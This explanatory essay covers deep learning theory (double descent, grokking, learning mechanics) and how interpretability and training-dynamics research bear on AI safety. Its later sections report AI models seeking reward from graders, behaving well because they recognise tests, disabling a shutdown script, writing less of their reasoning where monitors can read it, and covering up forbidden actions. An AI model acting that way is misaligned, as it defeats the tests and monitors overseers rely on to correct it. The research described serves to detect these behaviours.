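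In double descent, as a network's number of parameters grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as statisticians would expect, but then falls again. The error peaks at about the size where the network can just fit all its training examples. Linear models show the same effect, and the reason there is fairly clear. At the peak, only one setting of the weights fits every example, including the noisy ones, and those weights may be very large. A bigger model can fit the examples in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one with smaller weights.

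Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that regularisation or stopping training early, both normal in practice, should remove the peak. This may be why one generally doesn't appear in studies of scaling in language models and image Transformers. They also doubt that the number of parameters is a good measure of a model's complexity. Still, double descent led researchers to reconsider how a model can both memorise and generalise. It also suggests that a developer whose model gets worse as it grows might do well to try a much larger one.

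In grokking, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training data, but its accuracy on test data stays poor until much later, when it jumps. Researchers usually study this in small networks learning tasks such as arithmetic with remainders. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that the delay shrinks with more data. They also report that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed by 2025, and that producing it with other kinds of data took unusually large starting weights. The change looks sudden partly because researchers plot accuracy, while the loss often changes more gradually.

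Research on grokking has had some wider benefits. It prompted researchers to look for measures that show steady progress before test accuracy rises. One group traced a problem to numerical errors in softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and designed a more stable replacement. Others found that a model's performance on unfamiliar kinds of data can keep improving after its ordinary test score has levelled off.

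The lottery ticket hypothesis, proposed in 2019, is that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn equally well by itself, in no more training steps. To find this "winning ticket", researchers train the large network, remove its least important weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and train again. The effect seems to be common, but its application has failed. Finding the ticket requires training the large network first, so it saves no training, and later attempts to find tickets in advance have made little progress. Current chips also may not run such sparse networks much faster. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, said in 2023, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets".

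Jeffares and van der Schaar credit the lottery ticket idea with influencing methods for shrinking networks and for adapting them by changing only a few weights. This influence is harder to verify than the softmax example, because researchers were already removing unimportant weights before 2019 and might have developed some of the later methods anyway.

By 5 June 2025, the papers that introduced the three phenomena had 7,272 citations in total. At least one of the phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket" appeared in 149 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. These figures show that the topics are popular, but the conference counts include papers that mention a phrase only once. The figures also don't measure how many researchers spent months explaining an effect that hardly matters.

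### When is an explanation too narrow?

Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to use these puzzles to test and improve broad explanatory theories, which describe general features of deep learning and apply in new settings. They object to what they call narrow ad hoc hypotheses, explanations fitted to one phenomenon that imply nothing beyond it. The idea of an ad hoc hypothesis comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who criticised scientists for rescuing a theory with additions that could not be tested separately.

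One parody of explanations aimed at single puzzles counted the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters. The count tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking, for trivial reasons. Most starting weights are so small that they round to 0, which isn't prime. In the grokking experiment, the weights grew later in training, around when test accuracy rose, so more of them rounded to primes. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also had more parameters to count.

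The parody is a good warning against trusting a curve that happens to match, but it doesn't support ranking explanations by usefulness, because the prime count fails Woodward's test of intervention and can be rejected without considering its practical value. A better test of their position would be a true but narrow explanation, such as an account of exactly why large starting weights delay generalisation in one small network.

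One of the three objections that Jeffares and van der Schaar answer is that some research is driven by curiosity alone. They reply that the great majority of deep learning researchers want their work to be useful eventually. They cite a survey of values in machine learning papers, in which 96% of the papers appealed to performance and more than half to use in the real world. This evidence is about what researchers want, or what they think reviewers want, so it doesn't show that understanding has no value of its own.

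Another objection is that good researchers already look for broader implications. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that some do, but find that many papers explain one effect without connecting it to anything else. They admit that this judgement is subjective, and they don't measure how common such papers are.

The hardest objection is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will be useful. They answer that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that researchers and funders make such estimates all the time. That is reasonable, but their own examples show how noisy the estimates can be. They observe that much of the practical value of research on the three puzzles came as a by-product. For example, someone who began studying delayed generalisation in arithmetic would have had little reason to expect the work to lead to a better softmax.

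Some of their advice doesn't require guessing at future uses. Researchers can ask what an explanation predicts outside the setting where they found it, write down their hypotheses before running experiments, and compare rival explanations. They can also share code that reproduces an effect so that others don't have to rebuild it. Much of this work needs only small networks, so people without much computing power can do it.

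### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues aim for a general theory of deep learning. They believe one is already emerging, and they call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that describe motion. Gradients move a network through the space of possible parameter values, much as forces move objects through physical space. The theory would describe how training proceeds and predict broad statistics, such as the loss, rather than the value of each weight. It is also meant to predict typical behaviour accurately, whereas the theorems that Zhang and colleagues undercut gave worst-case guarantees.

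They cite five kinds of evidence. One is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. An example is the version of Rahimi's network with one weight per layer, which has to learn to multiply its input by s. If the weights start out equal and the training steps are very small, the product u of the two weights changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. Starting from a small value u₀, it gets halfway there after a time of

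ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s).

With u₀ = 0.001, this takes about 3.5 units of time when s = 1 and about 23 when s = 0.1. Under suitable conditions, a larger network without activation functions behaves like many of these small ones side by side, so it learns strong patterns in its data well before weak ones. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions first, although the equation doesn't apply to them exactly.

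Further evidence comes from infinitely wide networks, whose training depends on how the output is scaled. If theorists divide the output by the square root of the width, each weight hardly moves during training and the network doesn't learn new features. If they divide it by the width itself, the weights have to move further, and the network does learn features. Simon and colleagues show the same contrast in a network with only 200 neurons, trained to imitate one with three. When they made the output small, the neurons' weights grew and lined up with those of the three target neurons. When they made it large, the weights barely moved, though the loss still fell.

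Empirical laws are a third kind of evidence. Besides scaling laws and the edge of stability, Simon and colleagues describe neural collapse. Late in training, an image classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same output for all images in a class, and the class averages end up equally far apart. Theorists have since shown that this arrangement minimises a common loss function when training includes a little weight decay.

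Theories of hyperparameters, such as the rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones, provide further evidence. A simpler example is the rule that doubling the batch size requires doubling the learning rate. Suppose that gradient descent takes two small steps with learning rate η, using gradients g₁ and g₂ from two batches of equal size. The total change is −η(g₁ + g₂). A single step on both batches together uses the average gradient, (g₁ + g₂)/2, so it needs twice the learning rate to produce the same change. This works as long as the first step is too small to alter the gradients much. For optimisers such as Adam, other researchers have argued that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

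Finally, different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures when researchers gave them the same random noise. Language and vision models also seem to represent the world more similarly as they improve, though Simon and colleagues caution that this second finding depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

The evidence shows that researchers can explain many separate aspects of training, but it is weaker evidence that these explanations will fit together. Apart from a few special cases, the solvable networks either lack activation functions or don't learn features. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a unified treatment of networks that have activation functions and learn features.

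### What the theory would have to achieve

Simon and colleagues list seven requirements for learning mechanics:

- It should be fundamental, starting from the basic description of training and eventually justifying any extra assumptions.
- It should be mathematical, with exact statements about quantities.
- It should be predictive, so that simple experiments can check it.
- It should be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one picture, though not in every detail.
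- It should be intuitive, and prefer simple insights to technical difficulty.
- It should be useful, for instance by greatly reducing the need to tune hyperparameters.
- It should be humble, and state clearly where it stops working.

No current result meets all seven criteria. Scaling laws are predictive and useful, but nobody has derived them from the basic description of training. The theory of very wide networks that don't learn features is fundamental and mathematical, but it leaves out the feature learning that happens in most real networks.

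Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or artificial cases, and accept this for the sake of a simple account of realistic networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar value such cases, including puzzles like grokking, because they can expose mistakes in a broad theory. The two views are compatible only if theorists say beforehand which cases their theory covers. If they exclude grokking only after failing to predict it, they are making the kind of excuse Popper criticised.

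### Replies to the sceptics

Many researchers doubt that a general theory will come, because competent people have looked for one for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, and that some of the regularities they want to explain appeared only when models became very large. They also point out that more people are now working on the problem, that experiments are quick, and that other sciences took decades to develop. Earlier failures therefore don't rule out such a theory, but these points give little reason to expect one by any particular date.

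Another doubt is that theorists understand only objects far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will take a long time, but they argue that a theory of one part can be useful before there is a theory of the whole, as the transfer of hyperparameters shows. They also compare their work to the discovery that matter consists of atoms, which helped other scientists ask better questions long before anyone could calculate how a large molecule behaves.

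Some critics think the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. A learning method can't do well on every conceivable dataset, so its success must depend on something that real datasets share. Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both. Images and language have common regularities. In many languages, for example, word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very frequent words and most words rare.

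The results of Zhang and colleagues support this answer. Changing only the labels reduced the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 9.8%, so an explanation that ignores the data must fail. But a theory of the data alone could not explain why the plain network with three hidden layers reached only 52.4% on the same data with the true labels. That network had slightly more parameters than the Inception network and also fitted its training data perfectly.

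### How far the general theory has come

Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. Their paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also met with scepticism on internet forums where AI researchers discuss such work. One reviewer there doubted its stronger claims, but partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* after rereading the older literature. The reviewer had credited the rules for hyperparameter transfer to one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but found that they grew out of earlier work by several groups.

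That history begins in 1994, when Radford Neal showed that a very wide random network with one hidden layer behaves like a well-understood statistical model. Researchers at Google later studied how signals pass through deep random networks. Around 2018 other groups found a way to describe feature learning in wide networks, but only those with two layers. Yang extended these ideas to deeper networks and derived the transfer rules from them. The reviewer concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed.

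The reviewer still considered the larger claim far from established. None of this work explains why networks with so many parameters generalise, why particular designs work, or which features a network will learn. The transfer rules are the clearest practical success of modern theory, and by some accounts the only one, which gives little basis for predicting a theory that would guide the design of large language models.

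Another proposal is to start from different mathematics. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, an online series, argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions and objectives. It suggests building on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter values produce the same function. A reader commenting on the reviewer's second post suggested that singular learning theory already explains generalisation, because simpler functions correspond to more parameter values, so training is more likely to find them.

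Others replied that singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter values at once, while gradient descent follows a single path. One added that showing how large models could generalise well doesn't explain why they actually do. Sterkenburg and colleagues found the same kind of explanatory gap in other appeals to simplicity.

### Usefulness as a test

Jeffares and van der Schaar would rank possible explanations by how useful they are likely to be. Simon and colleagues advise young scientists against forcing a performance gain into a scientific paper, because this usually weakens the science and hardly affects practice. Simon and colleagues still want the finished theory to be useful, so the two groups disagree mainly about when to judge research by its usefulness.

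The history of hyperparameter transfer supports Simon and colleagues on this point. A theory of infinitely wide two-layer networks had no obvious application in 2018, and a funder who judged it by its likely effect on practice might have rejected it. But this is only one example, and it is remembered because it succeeded. Theorists also spent years studying very wide networks that don't learn features, work the reviewer called beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn".

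A demand for usefulness might have redirected some of the work on infinitely wide networks, but comparing the theory with real networks tested it more directly. Ordinary networks of limited width can outperform the infinite versions that don't learn features, so the theory leaves out something important. Researchers can make this comparison without guessing what engineers will need in ten years.

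Jeffares and van der Schaar also combine breadth and usefulness, which don't always go together. Finding that a rounding change had made Adam divide by zero explained only one failure, but it was very useful to the engineer whose network had stopped working. The equation for the two-layer network describes learning in a family of networks, but it may never improve a product. Jeffares and van der Schaar allow for the first case, since they accept that a narrow explanation can be worth having when the problem is common in practice. But their test gives a low rank to work like the equation, which Simon and colleagues consider a foundation.

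According to both papers, an explanation should make predictions beyond the cases that inspired it. This test is a better basis for choosing research than a guess about future use, and it applies equally to puzzles and general theories. An account of grokking passes if it correctly predicts when other networks will generalise late, while a theory of training that only redescribes effects engineers already knew about does not.

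Simon and colleagues propose a demanding test for their own programme, which is to calculate the exponent of a scaling law before anyone measures it. The calculation would have to start from measurements of the data, the network's design and the optimiser. With such a theory, developers could also estimate how much a larger model is likely to gain without first training a series of smaller ones.

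## Does making AI safe require explanations or only tools that work?

An engineer who wants a cheaper training run can try a new method and drop it if it fails. Developers of a powerful AI system may not get a second attempt if it proves unsafe, and the failure they fear most may never appear in a test. Many AI safety researchers therefore want explanations of how networks learn and behave. Others expect tools to make AI safe whether or not anyone knows why they work, just as such tools have improved performance. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once hoped to explain networks completely, but since 2025 both have moved towards work with more immediate uses.

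### What tests can't cover

Suppose that a company gives a model n tasks, chosen at random from the work it will do after release, and sees no harmful behaviour. If the model misbehaved on a fraction p of such tasks, the chance of seeing nothing wrong would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This chance is below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the company can therefore be fairly confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than 3 tasks in 10,000.

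The reasoning fails if later situations differ from the tests in a way that affects the model's behaviour. A company can't safely test a model by giving it control of a real power grid, and it can't create every opportunity the model might have in five years. To trust the model in such situations, people need a reason to think it will behave as it did in the tests. An explanation could provide one, just as physicists can predict the effect of a nuclear bomb without exploding it.

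Larger language models can do things that smaller ones can't, such as adding two-digit numbers, so tests on a small model don't show what a large one will do. Testing the large model isn't enough either if it can deceive its testers, because it could pass every test and still pursue other goals after release. Some safety researchers want a science of deep learning that would predict a model's abilities and goals from its design, data and training. They don't yet know, for example, whether training on people's ratings gives a model the goals its developers intended or only habits that earn good ratings.

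Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that nobody can reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out, because nobody understands the mechanisms inside these models. Talking to a model is a poor way to check for deception, since a deceptive model may lie. Developers also have to find jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by trial and error, but they might be able to block them all if they could see inside the model. Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

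People need some reason to trust a model beyond its test scores, but that reason might come from more experiments instead of a theory. OpenAI, for instance, reports on its alignment blog that it trained a model on realistic conversations, rewarding traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and that the improvement extended beyond the subjects used in training. Safety measures for steam boilers also came from practical experience, years before thermodynamics. But experiments may be less reliable for models than for boilers, because a model might behave better when it is being tested.

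### When a model performs for its grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model can learn to score well without learning the intended goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A language model might similarly learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that has learned the intended goal, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

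Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents describe the opposite preferences. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured

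grader gap = (share of comprehensions from the first copy) − (share from the second).

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The experiment compares two copies because a single copy might write more comprehensions simply after reading so much about them. Both copies read about both styles, but they read different accounts of who prefers which.

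Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed near zero, so the model had not become more obedient in general.

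They found the same pattern with honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but can't finish the task without it. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task at any cost. A developer who saw the late version keep its promises in a test couldn't assume it would keep them after the grading stopped.

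Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known dispositions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. That version's average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method can therefore detect a large change, but a positive gap alone doesn't mark a model as unusual, since the original also had one. The experiment also doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, because the versions of o3 tested came from a run without safety training.

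Højmark and colleagues got these results without examining the model's weights. They changed the model's beliefs and observed the effect on its behaviour, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense. They found a reason why good test scores might not carry over, but did not explain how the model represents the grader or why training had made it more important.

### Predicting which traits training will spread

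A theory that predicted reward-seeking before training would let developers change the training instead of testing for it afterwards. Teun van der Weij and colleagues began to build one in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They ask which pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses those pressures as measurable quantities, and they tested it on several training pipelines.

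A related work, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which is a simple way to see how selection spreads a trait. Let z be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of z is the trait's frequency, T. Suppose that one training step multiplies the probability of each response by a factor w, and that these factors average 1. The new frequency is the average of wz, so the change is

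ΔT = E[wz] − E[z] = Cov(w, z).

A trait spreads during training if the responses that have it gain more probability than the others. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers mention the grader, and that 60% of these are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. Then 44% of all answers are correct, including the 12% that are correct and mention the grader. If the model is trained to reproduce only the correct answers, in the same proportions, the share that mention the grader rises to 12/44, or 27%. This happens even if mentioning the grader did nothing to make the answers correct.

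In the simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking*, traits positively correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. The equation tracked these changes very closely, as expected, because it is true by arithmetic. Researchers can't use it to explain where a new trait comes from, because a trait that never appears has no covariance with anything. The hard part is knowing the covariance in advance, which requires knowing something about the training.

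Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. In a simplified calculation, training takes 2,000 steps, and each step multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.01. At the start, a shortcut that works in only one environment is 100,000 times as common as reward-seeking, which works everywhere. With a single environment, both grow at the same rate, so the shortcut stays 100,000 times as common. If the steps are split evenly across ten environments, each environment's shortcut succeeds in only 200 steps, which multiplies its odds by about 7. Reward-seeking succeeds in all 2,000, which multiplies its odds by about 440 million, so it ends up roughly 600 times as common as any one of the shortcuts.

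The calculation assumes that reward-seeking works as well as each shortcut and that no shortcut helps in a second environment. Real training is messier, and the intended behaviour might also work everywhere. In an earlier toy model from the blog post *Physics of RL*, enough variety similarly made up for a very low initial chance of reward-seeking.

If the prediction holds for large models, developers face an awkward choice, since they vary training to make models more generally useful. Højmark's results fit the prediction but don't test it, because they come from one run followed over time, with no comparison between more and less varied training. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on few environments and another on many, with equal computation, and compare the grader gaps. Like the proposed learning mechanics, this approach aims to predict broad statistics of training without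 explaining every weight.

### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability instead starts by studying the inside of a trained network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, and in image classifiers they found neurons that detected cars or wheels. But Amodei recalls that most neurons in language models responded to many unrelated words and ideas.

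The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction. With two neurons and three concepts, the directions might be

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

All three concepts affect the first neuron and two of them affect the second, so neither neuron has a clear meaning. But if only one concept is present at a time, we can still identify it from the two neurons' values together.

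A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover the directions. It takes in the activations x and computes strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative, for a large number of possible concepts, called features. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

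The first part measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. In the example, the activations (−1, 1.73) could be 2d₂ or d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃. Both are exact, but their total strengths are 2 and 5, so the penalty favours the first description, which uses a single concept.

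Anthropic used the method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One of them represented "genres of music that express discontent". When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so at least some features affect what a model does. But Amodei suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

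### Why Google DeepMind's team gave them lower priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team tried for months to reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of features. Their scores improved, but they didn't know how small the reconstruction error had to be before the features would be useful, or what they could learn about the model from a smaller error.

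Researchers learned more about the features found by sparse autoencoders when they tried to use them. They hoped that a classifier built from a few understandable features would generalise better to unfamiliar data than the usual linear probe, which detects a concept by taking a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. By and large, it did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. In one later study they seemed better at detecting personal information, but they did worse on text that was only in English.

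Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting ideas when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model. He said simple methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still considered them useful, but thought the field was putting too much effort into them.

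These results are better evidence about how useful the features are than about whether they are real. A probe learns from examples that people have labelled for the concept they care about, while a sparse autoencoder learns without labels, which gives the probe a large advantage. But nobody had shown that the features gave a complete account of the activations, and larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed.

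Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give another reason for caution. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance, and the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

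### Tests that a model recognised

The DeepMind team's favourite example of useful work came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them, so the score was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

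Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. They compared its activations on prompts that indicated a test with those on prompts that indicated a real conversation. The difference between the two, v, gives a direction for awareness of being tested. They then subtracted some multiple of it as the model worked:

x → x − αv.

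Partly suppressing this awareness raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Nanda notes that the suppression worked without anything close to a complete understanding of the model, and that sparse autoencoders did no better than simple subtraction.

The method depended on a modest explanation. Researchers had to suspect that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, and the intervention supported that suspicion. The 8% figure is harder to interpret, because the subtracted direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. Removing it would then have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues think this unlikely but say that researchers need to check for it. The tests were also rather artificial, so 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

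### Proxy tasks

Nanda and colleagues concluded from this experience that researchers should start with a "North Star", their term for a long-term goal that matters for safety. Researchers should then find a proxy task, which they can measure now and which tracks progress towards that goal. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from telling tests apart from real use, and the proxy task might be to suppress that ability in Sonnet 4.5. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the real goal.

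They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one of their own experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through mathematics problems on a computer. It had been told that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. By reading the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, the team found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after a similar clarification, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

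Proxy tasks can mislead people too. A lie detector might do well on a test by catching models that write down their intention to lie, but miss a model that hides it. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy might differ from the real goal. Benchmarks have the same weakness, but researchers are supposed to abandon a proxy task once it stops being informative.

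A proxy task can also measure understanding. In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. Amodei mentions a similar exercise in which several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Nanda and colleagues accept even a simple prediction about an intervention's effect, as long as the question matters for safety. They still see a place for explanations, but they want evidence that an explanation is true and a reason to think it matters.

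### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly tried to explain fully how models work by breaking them into understandable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

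Models have become harder to supervise from the outside. Developers often look for problems by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is a less reliable guide than an earlier model's. Anthropic therefore wants to monitor activations directly.

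Another reason is that AI systems have now misbehaved in practice. In 2025 Amodei wrote that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions. By the end of 2026, AI systems including Claude had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Interpretability can help investigators find out what led a model to act this way.

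Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful than attempts to explain the model completely. Anthropic uses these tools in monitors for its working systems, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also still does some basic research on how models think and how training affects their behaviour in new situations. The second question matters most to the argument about untested situations, because monitors can only catch a problem once it appears.

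The two teams differ on how to organise the work. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the work. His team starts with an interesting question and tries many things until someone understands what is going on. The DeepMind team also lets researchers follow their curiosity, but only for a set period, often two weeks. They then look for a task that would show whether they have found something true and useful.

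### Could this approach miss the great discoveries?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the DeepMind team's post that people can rarely say in advance how a major scientific breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years, they might never have started. Ngo also complained more broadly that many safety researchers now look for small improvements and have stopped trying to understand intelligence well enough to solve alignment. He considered DeepMind's approach more principled than much of this work but still a step in the same direction.

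Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, answered that most progress comes from such small improvements and that they can reduce the risk substantially. Nanda agreed, and he doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment once and for all. A new way of understanding AI might reduce the risk even more, or people might waste a lot of time looking for it.

The origins of hyperparameter transfer give Ngo some support, though Carnot's work on steam engines shows that a practical aim can still lead to a deep discovery. Nanda and colleagues accept that the most important insights may come from undirected research, and members of the team disagree about how much of it there should be. They respond that researchers need some way to notice when an idea is going nowhere. After a two-week check, researchers can still decide to continue with a hard problem or try another approach to it.

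The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection: a field can't pursue understanding and better scores side by side, because scores will determine which work survives. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, but reviewers compare the results with simple methods that treat the model as a black box. Research that beats those methods survives, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works. The essay's example is tools that turn activations into text. Users can't trace which part of an activation produced a particular explanation, and the tool may describe thoughts that the model never had. The essay advises, "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

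The failed explanation of batch normalisation showed that this danger is real, but the alternative has its own. The DeepMind team spent months improving a score for sparse autoencoders that was supposed to track understanding, and could not say what they had learned. A task such as finding a hidden goal is harder to complete without understanding something, though it is still an imperfect test. Nanda and colleagues note that investigators in the hidden-goal study had access to training documents, some of them obviously suspicious, so they could solve part of the problem with a good search.

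### Is a complete explanation possible?

Some researchers still want a full account of how networks work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people do this kind of research, and lists Leo Gao of OpenAI among them. In a 2025 essay, Gao argued that understanding mechanisms makes it easier to choose between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He also argued that future AI systems may differ greatly from present ones, so a safety method that merely scores well today could fail on them without warning, and is more likely to keep working if people know why it works now.

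Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the ambitious project was a mistake from the beginning. In 2021 he left interpretability out of a list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety, and he responded to DeepMind's announcement by saying the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. In his view, a large network is a complex system, like the weather, and may have no description that is both faithful and short enough for people to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording had made a similar argument about networks that recognise images. Hendrycks prefers to study how a model represents broad concepts, such as honesty, without tracing every connection between neurons.

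The newest evidence on the other side comes from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his October 2026 paper, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image classifier with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, but the same model size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also reports that people can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

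If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders may address a problem that modern networks hardly have, so their poor results would be a weak reason to give up on full explanations. But he presents this as a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also different from knowing what the whole network will do, much as a list of every worker's job doesn't explain a company's decisions. The dead salmon also shows why a plausible label for a neuron needs testing. A stronger test would use the labels to predict how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

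Hendrycks's objection doesn't apply to every kind of explanation. Lindsey's team learned why Sonnet 4.5 did so well on its tests without a complete account of the model, and van der Weij and colleagues make predictions about training without referring to individual neurons. But an incomplete account can't prove that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive. Researchers who want that guarantee need something close to the full explanation that Hendrycks considers out of reach, though partial explanations can still help them lower the risk.

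### Could understanding make AI more dangerous?

Another commenter asked Ngo whether curiosity about intelligence had created the danger. For most of AI's history, until commercial motives took over, researchers advanced the field because they wanted to know how minds work. If researchers now discover how networks learn, companies could use that knowledge to build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

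Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, but that deep learning succeeded by postponing that aim and pursuing scores that were easy to measure. On this view, the lack of curiosity was the problem. Ngo admitted that such a story is easy to fit to past events. It does agree with the field's recent record, however. If capabilities can grow without explanations but safety can't, explanations should help safety more than capabilities.

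However, explanations can also serve aims other than safety. Theories of training have already helped developers tune large models more cheaply and design the optimiser Muon. Amodei planned to use interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need reasons for a decision. The Price equation applies to useful traits as well as harmful ones, so a developer who can use it to predict which traits will spread could also make a model more capable.

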